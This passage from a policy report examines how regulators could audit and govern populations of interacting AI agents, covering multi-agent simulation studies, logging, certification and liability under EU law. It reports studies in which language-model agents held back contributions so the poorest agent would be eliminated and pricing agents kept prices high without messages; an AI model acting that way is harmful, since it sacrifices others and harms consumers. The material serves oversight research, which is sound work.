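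### Chen's experiment with five rules

The rules around the agents also matter. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chen (2026) changed only one rule and kept the agents and their task the same.

Three agents share 12 units of resources and have three rounds to pay enough into a common fund to reach a target. If the fund is still short at the end, all the remaining agents are eliminated. The rule that Chen varied determines what happens after an earlier round falls short:

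- nobody is eliminated until the end (all or nothing);
- one agent goes at random;
- the agents vote one out;
- the poorest agent goes;
- the richest agent goes.

Elimination stands in for penalties that a real agent might face, such as a shutdown or a budget cut. The 12 units can be divided in 19 ways, and there are 12 possible targets, which makes 228 contexts. Chen ran every context under every rule with seven models, for 33,924 games in total. In each game, all three agents ran on the same model. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated.

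| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

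Changing the rule altered the share of agents eliminated by between 22 percentage points (GPT-4.1 nano) and 58 (Claude Haiku 4.5). The all-or-nothing rule was safest for six of the seven models. With Gemini 3 Pro, however, it eliminated 41% of agents, compared with 9% under the rule that put the richest agent at risk, which was the most dangerous rule for four other models.

The rule that eliminates the poorest agent shows how the harm arises. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. If nobody contributes in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated, and the other two still have 11 units, enough to reach the target later. Those two could have contributed enough in the first round to save everyone. Under this rule, the poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were holding back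 so that it would be.

Chen then removed the sentence that told GPT-5.1 agents who would be eliminated, without changing the rule. In single-round games, elimination of the poorest fell from 81% to 22%. With three rounds it was 65%, because agents worked out the rule after seeing who was eliminated first. An auditor who ran only one round would have concluded that hiding the rule solved most of the problem.

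Reading the agents' reasoning would not have been a good substitute for running the games. Gemini 3 Pro devoted a similar share of its reasoning to rank or exploiting others under the "poorest" rule (44%) and the "richest" rule (48%), but the "poorest" rule eliminated five times as many agents.

A marketplace could use the same method to test its own rules. It might keep the pricing agents unchanged and compare the results when they receive rivals' prices immediately with the results when they receive them a day late.

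Chen accepts that the game is very simple. The agents cannot talk or form coalitions, and three agents cannot reproduce a danger that appears only with 50. Chen also tested only groups made up of a single model, which are seven of the 84 possible groups of three when models can repeat. The study is good evidence that a rule can change how safe a group is, but a regulator cannot use its figures to choose a rule for a real market.

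### Kohli's simulated wealth managers

An audit can also go wrong by measuring the wrong thing, which is the main lesson of Kohli's October 2026 study of AI wealth managers. In the simulation, each client has an agent that forms a view of 20 large US companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk daily and trades. Agents that use the same provider's model share part of their views. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after their client has lost 15%. Kohli takes the underlying share returns from real data for 1990 to 2022 and adds the effect of the agents' own trading.

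The measure of harm is the five-day fall in the share index, caused by the agents themselves, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It was roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as the fall caused by simulated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days.

The obvious thing for an auditor to check is how many providers the agents depend on. Kohli calculates that, at current market shares, the views of millions of agents are about as varied as those of two independent investors:

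effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (r + (1 − r)H)]

Here *h* is the share of an agent's view that is specific to the client (0.4), *r* is the share of the rest that all models have in common (0.48), and *H* measures how concentrated the providers are (0.66, where 1 means a single provider). The result is 2.0. Even with an unlimited number of providers, it would rise only to 3.5.

Yet spreading the clients evenly over ten providers barely changed how far the market fell. Shared views mostly made agents sell one company's shares to buy another's, while the automatic risk checks made them sell everything at once, whichever model they used.

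Provider shares mattered when one provider's model received false information. A mistake of the same size caused a peak fall of 1.05% when the provider served 80% of agents and 0.19% when it served 10%. An auditor testing the effect of a faulty model should therefore measure how concentrated the providers are, and one testing for market-wide selling should measure how the agents trade.

#### The fragility index

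For market-wide selling, Kohli proposes an index that a supervisor could calculate without seeing inside any agent:

fragility = 10,000 × *Y* × *σ* × √*s* / (1 − *k*)

*Y* is how strongly trading moves prices, *σ* is the market's daily volatility, *s* is how much the agents' combined daily trading varies, as a share of market volume, and *k* is the feedback gain from the earlier trading example. With *Y* = 1, *σ* = 1%, *s* = 4% and *k* = 0.2, the index is 25. If *s* rises to 16%, the index doubles to 50.

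Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with widely varying settings, using the first half of each to predict the worst falls in the second half. On economies not used to fit the prediction, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, the similarity of their views 12%, and the concentration of providers none.

This test is weaker than it seems because the index and the simulated markets both assume that prices move with the square root of the amount traded, a rule that real markets may not follow closely. The typical error was also large, at 0.39 percentage points against a median fall of 0.87%.

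#### Measuring correlation without pooling client data

A supervisor who wants to know whether agents trade alike does not need to see each client's trades. Each platform can rescale every agent's trades so that they average zero and have a variance of one, then report only the sum. For *N* agents with an average correlation of *ρ*, the square of the total across all platforms averages

*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*

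An auditor could test whether agents trade alike by dividing the variance of their combined trades by the average variance of a single agent's trades. With 1,000 independent agents, the ratio is 1,000, because most of their trades cancel out. If they all trade identically, it is 1,000,000. A ratio of 300,700 would mean an average correlation of 0.3 between pairs of agents.

The platforms can hide even their own sums from the supervisor. For example, each pair of platforms could agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its sum and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel in the total, so the supervisor sees only the total. Adding a little more noise to the total prevents anyone from working out a single client's trades. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the typical error from this noise was only 0.2%.

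#### What reduced the selling

Giving the agents different thresholds for their risk checks reduced the agent-driven fall by 52%, much as varied cut-off frequencies made Germany's solar inverters safer. Spreading trades over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on agents' trading in turbulent markets reduced the fall by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and bought back before the end. The agents in all these simulations follow fixed rules and are not language models, and nobody yet has large-scale data on how real agents trade. Auditors can therefore rely on Kohli's results more for deciding what to measure than for predicting the size of the next crash.

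### What live data an audit needs

To compare a simulation with a real market, the auditor has to know which actions came from which agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose giving each instance of an agent its own identifier, since instances of one design can have different users, tools and memories. The identifier could link to certificates, to the person or company responsible, and to any helper agents the instance created. An earlier proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), points out that agents may need to see each other's identifiers before anyone can spot risks that involve several of them.

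Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, so that a website can distinguish their traffic from people's. The marketplace could encourage agents to use such a channel by letting them make more requests there. But if few agents used it, the auditor would see an unrepresentative part of the population.

An auditor can use identifiers to tell who acted and logs to tell what happened. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists three kinds of record: messages between agents, actions such as bids and prices, and what the agents read from or write to memory. Messages alone would not reveal the kind of collusion that Fish and colleagues found, because their pricing agents never sent each other any.

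Current law provides only part of what an auditor would need. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the Act does not specify a format for recording an agent's session, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes, so two companies' logs of the same exchange might not match up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the EU's register omits agents outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, probably the majority of agents. The omitted agents include pricing agents.

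Even complete logs cover only situations that have arisen. If no seller has cut prices sharply, an auditor cannot learn from the logs how rivals would respond. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes filling such gaps with targeted tests. In the marketplace, the auditor could open a test shop, cut its prices and watch what the other agents do.

An auditor can use incident databases to choose scenarios to simulate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, and in 380 of them the agent itself took the action. However, a list of incidents omits the occasions when nothing went wrong, so an auditor cannot use it to estimate how often agents fail.

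The auditor should compare the simulation's predictions with results that were not used to build it. If the simulation predicts higher prices only where every seller uses an agent, the auditor can compare prices in categories where none, some or all of the sellers use agents, as researchers did with German petrol stations. If the pattern does not appear, the auditor should distrust the simulation's other predictions too.

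### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Logs of shopping agents would reveal what people buy, and perhaps their illnesses or debts. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people could also discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use identifiers to pick out valuable targets. They say a trusted intermediary could keep people's identities private and disclose them only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. In some cases, it would be enough to confirm that a real person is responsible for an agent without naming that person.

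*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent without registering every agent beforehand. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. The company that hosts the agent's model then searches its logs for that text to find the account running the agent. This could identify the owner of one harmful agent, but it would not count the agents in a population or work for agents whose owners run the model on their own computers.

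Companies also worry about revealing their pricing strategies, which may be their most valuable secrets. In the United States, trading firms' objections to sharing their code helped defeat Regulation AT. An auditor does not need the code, because sellers could submit their agents to a sealed test environment that records only prices and sales. Those records might still reveal part of a strategy, so competitors should see only the overall findings.

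Sums like Kohli's protect both clients and companies, but they show only that agents act alike, not which ones are responsible. They can also reveal individual decisions. In the example of the 200 employers, a total for each applicant would identify the 50 people whom everyone rejected, but a total of 200 rejections would also disclose what each employer decided. The intermediary could keep the individual totals private and publish only the number of applicants whom every employer rejected.

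### When the finding lapses

Chen's proposed certificate, written Φ(*c*, *P*), lists the rules that passed in context *c* with population *P*. To pass, a rule must keep two rates below limits chosen in advance: how often the whole group fails, and how often agents sacrifice one member when they could have saved everyone. The certificate must also state the remaining risks and what the operator must monitor. Chen would require a new test after any change to the model, the instructions, the rule or how the agents are connected.

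A certificate would require many more games than Chen's experiment, which ran four to six for each combination of context, rule and model. That is enough to compare averages across 228 contexts but not to certify one of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53% after four games without a failure. To rule out a rate above 1%, the auditor would need 299 games in a row without a failure.

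Retesting a large population after every change would be impractical. If providers updated each of the marketplace's 50 types of agent twice a year, the auditor would have to retest every three or four days. The auditor could instead let the finding stand until updated agents account for, say, 10% of sales. Each type appears in about 20 of the 100 sampled groups, so after a change to one important agent, the auditor would have to rerun those 20 groups and the simulations of the whole market.

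Someone also has to watch the marketplace between audits. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need to monitor continuously how agents behave in use, because periodic reports may not be enough for effective oversight. If live prices move far from what the audit predicted, its finding should lapse, even if no provider has announced a change.

Lapse conditions are useless unless the certifier enforces them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites certified by TrustARC were less trustworthy than sites without its certification.

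## Which options do regulators have, and who would be answerable?

The table compares a population audit with five other ways a regulator could deal with harms from interacting agents. Nobody appears to have published cost estimates for any of them, so the cost column shows only who would pay and whether the burden would be heavy or light.

| Option | Object | Duty holder | Evidence | Remedy | Cost | Basis in EU law |
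|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit certification with interaction tests | One agent | Its provider | Tests against simulated counterparts | Redesign, or no sale | Moderate per provider, heaviest for small firms | AI Act, for high-risk agents |
| Unit standards from population studies | One feature of an agent | Standards body (study), provider (compliance) | A population study, then a simple test | Redesign or retrofit | One expensive study, then cheap tests | AI Act standards, for high-risk agents |
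| Certification of the meeting place | A platform, protocol or orchestrator | Its operator | Checks of its rules, admissions and logs | New rules, or exclusion of agents | High for a few operators | Partly the Digital Services Act, otherwise new law |
| Public population audits | The agents in one market | A public body | Simulations, trials and live data | A finding for other authorities to act on | High, for taxpayers or through a levy | Voluntary audits now, compulsory ones need new law |
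| Extra duties for widely used models | A general-purpose model | Its provider | Shared errors and number of dependent agents | Fixes and staged updates | Moderate for a few large firms | AI Act for systemic-risk models, otherwise new law |
| Activity limits and circuit breakers | Activity in one market | The host or an authority | Live measurements | A slowdown or halt | Low, except when a halt stops harmless trade | Financial law for trading, mostly new law elsewhere |

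### Testing each agent against likely counterparts

Requiring interaction tests for single agents would change the law least. Nugteren argues that as agents from different companies interact more often, providers will find it harder to call the resulting risks unforeseeable, and Article 9 of the AI Act already covers foreseeable risks. The European Commission could confirm in guidance that Article 9 covers these risks, and technical standards could then specify the tests.

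Nugteren would divide the work according to what each company can observe. The model's provider would document how the model is known to behave around other systems. The agent's provider and deployer, who know where the agent will operate, would do most of the testing. Nugteren also wants templates that help buyers specify logging and safeguards before they choose an agent, because the Act gives them no standard way to do so.

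The cost of testing would fall hardest on small firms. If the tests cost €50,000 for each new version of an agent, a provider with 2,000 customers would pay €25 per customer, and one with 20 would pay €2,500. If this cost drove small providers out of the market, more customers would depend on the same few agents, which would make correlated failures worse. Exempting small firms would not be safe either, since 50 small trading agents can cause a crash together. A public test environment that supplied other agents to test against would lower the cost without exempting anyone.

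These tests would be compulsory only for high-risk agents, so some researchers want to widen that category. Nugteren cites a proposal by Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo for a "Risk Jump", under which a high degree of autonomy would make an agent high-risk whatever its purpose. Nugteren also cites The Future Society's argument that agents' autonomy, tool use and coordination may justify updating the Act's list.

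However, autonomy is an imperfect guide to population risk. The pricing software at German petrol stations could only set prices, yet margins rose where competing stations all used it. An AI research assistant with far more freedom might rarely interact with other agents.

### Standards based on population studies

A random delay before retrying is one example of a unit standard that comes from studying a population. This option is easier for small firms, because someone else pays for the study and each provider only has to pass a simple test. In Germany, network operators and the solar industry studied the 50.2 hertz problem together. For AI agents, there is no equivalent of a grid operator that has both the data and a strong reason to study it.

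The Act's risk management rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so such a standard could include a rule that keeps hospitals' ordering agents from failing together, but probably not one that only keeps petrol prices low.

### Certifying the place where agents meet

An orchestrator is software, often itself an agent, that divides a task among other agents and checks their work. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) call for a "fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer". They reason that an orchestrator directs many agents, so its mistakes can spread further than those of any one of them.

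Hacker and Holweg offer only limited support for certifying orchestrators. Their proposals include a minimum schedule of human oversight for autonomous agents in high-risk uses, but no separate certificate for orchestrators. An orchestrator also usually serves one company, so certifying it would cover that company's multi-agent system but not the interactions between two rival sellers' pricing agents, which have no orchestrator in common.

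A protocol connects rivals' agents but governs only the form of their messages. A certifier could check that the protocol identifies each sender and leaves a usable log. But a correctly formatted message could still contain a false claim, and pricing agents can keep prices high without sending any messages.

A platform is the most promising of the three for a population with a host. Its operator is a legal person that can set rules, cap requests and exclude agents. But the operator may not want the same outcome as the public. If a marketplace takes a 10% commission and its sellers' agents push a price from €100 to €105, the marketplace earns 50 cents more per sale, as long as customers keep buying. An operator might also cite safety as a reason to exclude agents that compete with its own. A certifier would have to check for both problems.

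### Audits by a public body

A population has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a declaration, pay a fine or appeal against a decision. This is a good reason not to issue certificates to populations, but a weaker objection to auditing them, because an audit can produce a finding about the population while the resulting duties fall on companies and hosts. On the open web, there may be nobody to take on those duties. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

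Competition law is another obstacle, because rival sellers who shared their pricing plans to make their agents safer could break the rules against cartels, even if they never agreed on a price. The law could instead require each company to give its data to a public body, which would publish only totals. Even totals can reveal too much. In a town with two petrol stations, each could subtract its own profit from the published total and learn its rival's, so the body would need to combine figures from several towns before publishing.

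Certification can also give false assurance. Suppose 1,000 marketplaces apply for a certificate and 100 of them are dangerous. If the audit detects 70 of those and never fails a safe one, 930 marketplaces pass, including 30 dangerous ones. About 97% of the certificates would be deserved, but customers of the 30 dangerous marketplaces might take fewer precautions than before. An auditor could reduce this risk by publishing what it tested and when the result expires, and by not calling any marketplace "safe".

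Public audits would also need skilled staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents effectively takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. A levy on large platforms and model providers could pay for the audits, but the public body would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

### Extra duties for widely used models

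If the Commission designated a widely used model as posing systemic risk, it could expect the provider to look for errors that spread to many products, as long as those errors met the Act's narrow definition.

Other duties could address dependence itself by requiring a provider to report how many agents use its model in each sector, warn customers before changing it, or release updates in stages. Suppose 100 hospitals use ordering agents built on one model and an update contains a serious fault. If every agent updates on the same day, the fault affects all 100 hospitals, but if five update first and the rest wait a week, 95 may avoid it. Staged updates would not help the 50 applicants whom all 200 employers reject, because no single employer would notice the fault within a week.

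Hacker and Holweg consider a related category, "GPAI agents", which covers general-purpose agents that many companies build into their own products. One of their examples is a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world. It would not be on the Act's high-risk list, and its model might be too small to trigger extra duties. Addressing its risks once, at the source, would be more efficient than asking every customer to do it.

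They nevertheless see no urgent need for the category. They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already regulates. They add that new rules would burden the many small firms that build agents on other companies' models, and that cybersecurity and liability laws cover some of the remaining risk. Their own example gives reason to doubt this conclusion, because the harm from a bad update depends on how many laptops receive it, which an evaluation of the model does not measure.

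### Activity limits and separate agent economies

Activity limits and circuit breakers, which regulators already use in finance, work without anyone identifying the agent at fault. For example, a marketplace could set a limit on how far prices may move in an hour and pause trading if they exceed it.

The limit has to be loose enough that ordinary trade rarely triggers it. If ordinary trade crosses it in one hour out of every thousand, the marketplace will stop about nine times a year. If a real crash would happen once a decade, that makes almost 90 false alarms for each useful halt. Circuit breakers also do little about slow or steady harms, such as permanently high prices.

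Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), who work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, propose more separation. Their paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, describes a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade with one another in linked digital markets. Barriers between these markets and the human economy, perhaps including a separate currency for agents, would make it harder for a crash to spread. If agents could exchange only €1 million of their currency for euros each day, a panic among them could move no more than that through the exchange each day.

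Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to do things for people. They also point out that no single company controls how separate the two economies are. Blocking money from crossing between them would not contain every consequence of a crash inside the sandbox. If the crash prevented a hospital's agent from ordering medicine, patients outside would suffer.

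They also suggest that automated overseers watch agent markets, freeze malfunctioning agents, hold suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to people. The overseers would have to use different models from the agents they watch, or they might miss the same errors the agents miss.

### Which options need new law

Current EU law supports interaction tests and individual standards for high-risk agents, and some extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. It also requires very large platforms to assess and audit their own services, and trading venues to have a way to halt trading. A public body could audit volunteers without new legislation, possibly in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision.

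Regulators would need an amendment or a new law to make smaller platforms obtain a certificate, compel all the agents in a market to take part in an audit, or limit how many agents may depend on one model. They would also need one to introduce general circuit breakers outside finance or apply an autonomy threshold beyond the Act's eight high-risk areas.

The Commission's draft guidelines could make a threshold less important, because they would already treat many general-purpose agents as high-risk. A month before the draft appeared, however, Hacker and Holweg concluded that a general purpose alone does not make an agent high-risk under the Act.

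### Finding the agent at fault

If agents from several companies cause harm, a regulator or court may want to know whose agent was to blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could work this out. The researchers collected 184 records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, 126 assembled by a program and one designed by hand.

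For each failure, three experts looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o, using three methods. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake.

When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but found the right step in only about 9%. When it read step by step, it found the right step in 14.2% of cases. None of the three methods achieved both the 53.5% and the 14.2%. Random guesses would have picked the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12%. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

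The experts spent about 84 hours on the work, or just under half an hour per log. That would be practical after a serious accident, but not for every failed transaction.

AI methods have improved since then. On the same logs, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 71.2% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 55.2% in identifying the step, for the program-assembled systems. For the hand-designed system, the figures were 63.8% and 29.3%. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% and 63.9% on a different set of failures, so its results are not directly comparable. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent failures out of its tests because existing methods already handle nearly all of them, which suggests that the remaining difficulty comes from having several agents.

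Determining which company is at fault would be harder than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues had complete logs of agents working together on a shared task, and held one agent responsible for each failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many failure-attribution datasets assume one clear root cause, and cites studies that consider the search for a single faulty step poorly defined. It also warns that the usual position of mistakes in a log can distort accuracy scores.

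Zhang and colleagues' methods were more reliable across many failures than for any single failure. In the hand-designed system, all three methods correctly identified which agent most often made the decisive error. A regulator could therefore use such methods to choose which agents to inspect, even while the methods are not accurate enough to decide who should pay for a particular accident.

### When every agent is a cause, or none is

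Some population harms can't be traced to a decisive error. In the earlier example, 60,000 agents retry a payment at the same moment and overwhelm the service. If any one of them had waited, the service would still have received 59,999 requests and failed. If an agent is to blame only when the harm would not have happened without its retry, then none of them is to blame.

In the trading example, the same test assigns too much blame. Forty agents turn a 1% fall in prices into a 5% fall. Removing any one of them would have reduced the fall to about 4.55%, so each agent seems responsible for 0.45 percentage points. Those shares add up to 18 points, although the 40 agents together added only four.

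An equal split would assign each agent 0.1 points. If the agent had been the only one in the market, it would have added 0.02. All three figures are accurate for the same agent, and they differ because each is based on comparing the market with a different alternative. An equal split seems fair when the agents are identical. When they differ in size or how strongly they react, the law would need a rule, preferably one chosen before anyone knew who would benefit from it.

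### Withdrawing approval from an agent that broke no rule

Suppose a regulator approves 40 trading agents, ten more arrive, and the market becomes unstable. The provider of one of the original agents could fairly object to losing its approval, because its agent has not changed and has followed every rule, and the danger appeared only when the new agents arrived.

Withdrawal does not have to be a punishment, though the objection would be decisive if it were. The EU banned most uses of three neonicotinoids because of the risk to bees, not because their makers had broken a rule. Germany changed the settings of solar inverters that had complied with the old standard, and made network operators pay for the work instead of the inverters' owners.

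Article 82 of the AI Act already lets authorities act against high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 82*, the provider must correct every affected system on the EU market. The authority must inform the Commission, which decides whether the measures are justified and can propose others.

It is less clear whether an authority could use this rule to withdraw the system. Article 79, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, provides for bans, withdrawals and recalls when an operator fails to correct a non-compliant system in time. Article 82 requires only "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk and does not mention withdrawal.

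The regulator would also have to decide which companies should withdraw or adjust their agents. With 50 agents, the combined gain is 1, and reducing it to 0.8 would keep a 1% fall from growing beyond 5%. The regulator could do this by removing ten agents or by making all 50 react 20% less strongly. Removing the ten newest would protect established firms from competition, and removing ten at random would ruin some firms by chance. An equal reduction avoids both problems and does not require anyone to be at fault.

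Treating every agent the same does not always work. The ten ranking agents share a model, and the regulator needs some of them to switch to another while the rest stay. It could ask for volunteers and compensate them, perhaps from a levy on those that stay.

Withdrawing the certificate would be easier to justify if it had included a limit of 40 such agents from the start, because the provider could have planned for withdrawal. The provider's customers would also need time to find a replacement, unless the danger was immediate.

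### Who pays for the harm

*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the AI Act for lacking a clear way to attribute liability for the emergent behaviour of combined systems. This is true, but the Act is mainly a product-safety law, and most claims for compensation depend on other laws, including contract law, national negligence rules and the EU's Product Liability Directive.

When only one company's agent is involved, it is often simple to determine who is answerable. Hacker and Holweg describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline tried to present the chatbot as a separate agent, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable.

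The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and some harms that involve several companies. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If defective products from two providers cause the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it.

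The victim still has to show that a product was defective, which may be impossible if every agent behaved reasonably. The Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not missing out on a job or paying more for petrol.

Letting victims claim the full amount from any one company helps them because they don't have to work out each company's share. But they will usually sue the richest company, even if it contributed little, and that company may recover nothing from small firms that have no money.

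Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. This could work for companies that deploy their agents together under a contract, because the companies could agree in it who manages the group and who pays. Rival pricing agents have no such contract, shared money or common management.

A marketplace could fill part of this gap with a compensation fund. If sellers paid 0.1% of €500 million in annual sales, the fund would receive €500,000 a year and could compensate victims without identifying a culprit. But a flat rate would give sellers no reason to choose safer agents. The marketplace could charge sellers more if their agents react strongly in tests, as insurers charge riskier drivers more.

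### Investigating without looking for a culprit

A company that expects its logs to be used against it has a reason to keep few of them. Aviation handles a similar problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

After the collision over Überlingen in 2002, German investigators recommended that pilots always follow their collision avoidance system, even if a controller tells them otherwise. A Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company. The investigators did not have to wait for the court before proposing a rule that could prevent a repeat, and their investigation did not protect anyone from prosecution.

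An AI incident investigator would need the power to collect logs from every company involved. It could then recreate the incident, change one agent or rule at a time, and publish recommendations. The law could stop courts from using what staff told the investigator but still let courts use the original logs. If the logs were protected too, a company could keep damaging records out of court by handing them to the investigator first.

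Nugteren suggests voluntary pilots to explore what companies could disclose after a joint investigation. The investigator should probably be independent of the body that approved the agents, because the approved standard may have helped cause the problem, as it did with Germany's solar inverters.

### Is there enough evidence to act?

The lack of serious accidents between different companies' AI agents is a reason for caution about regulating them. Hacker and Holweg call the case for regulating widely used general-purpose agents as a separate category "more theoretical than empirically grounded". Nugteren answers this kind of argument by citing the "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*, in which waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Populations of agents may also be harder to govern once businesses depend on them.

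How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. Common log formats and voluntary joint tests cost little, are easy to change and would help show how serious the danger is. A compulsory certificate for a whole market would be expensive, and its designers would have to guess which harms to test for.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials in regulatory sandboxes, such as agents that manage a university's energy use, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. These would provide real data at limited risk. But each trial would have a host and a known list of participants, so regulators would still learn little about agents that interact with unfamiliar agents on the open web.
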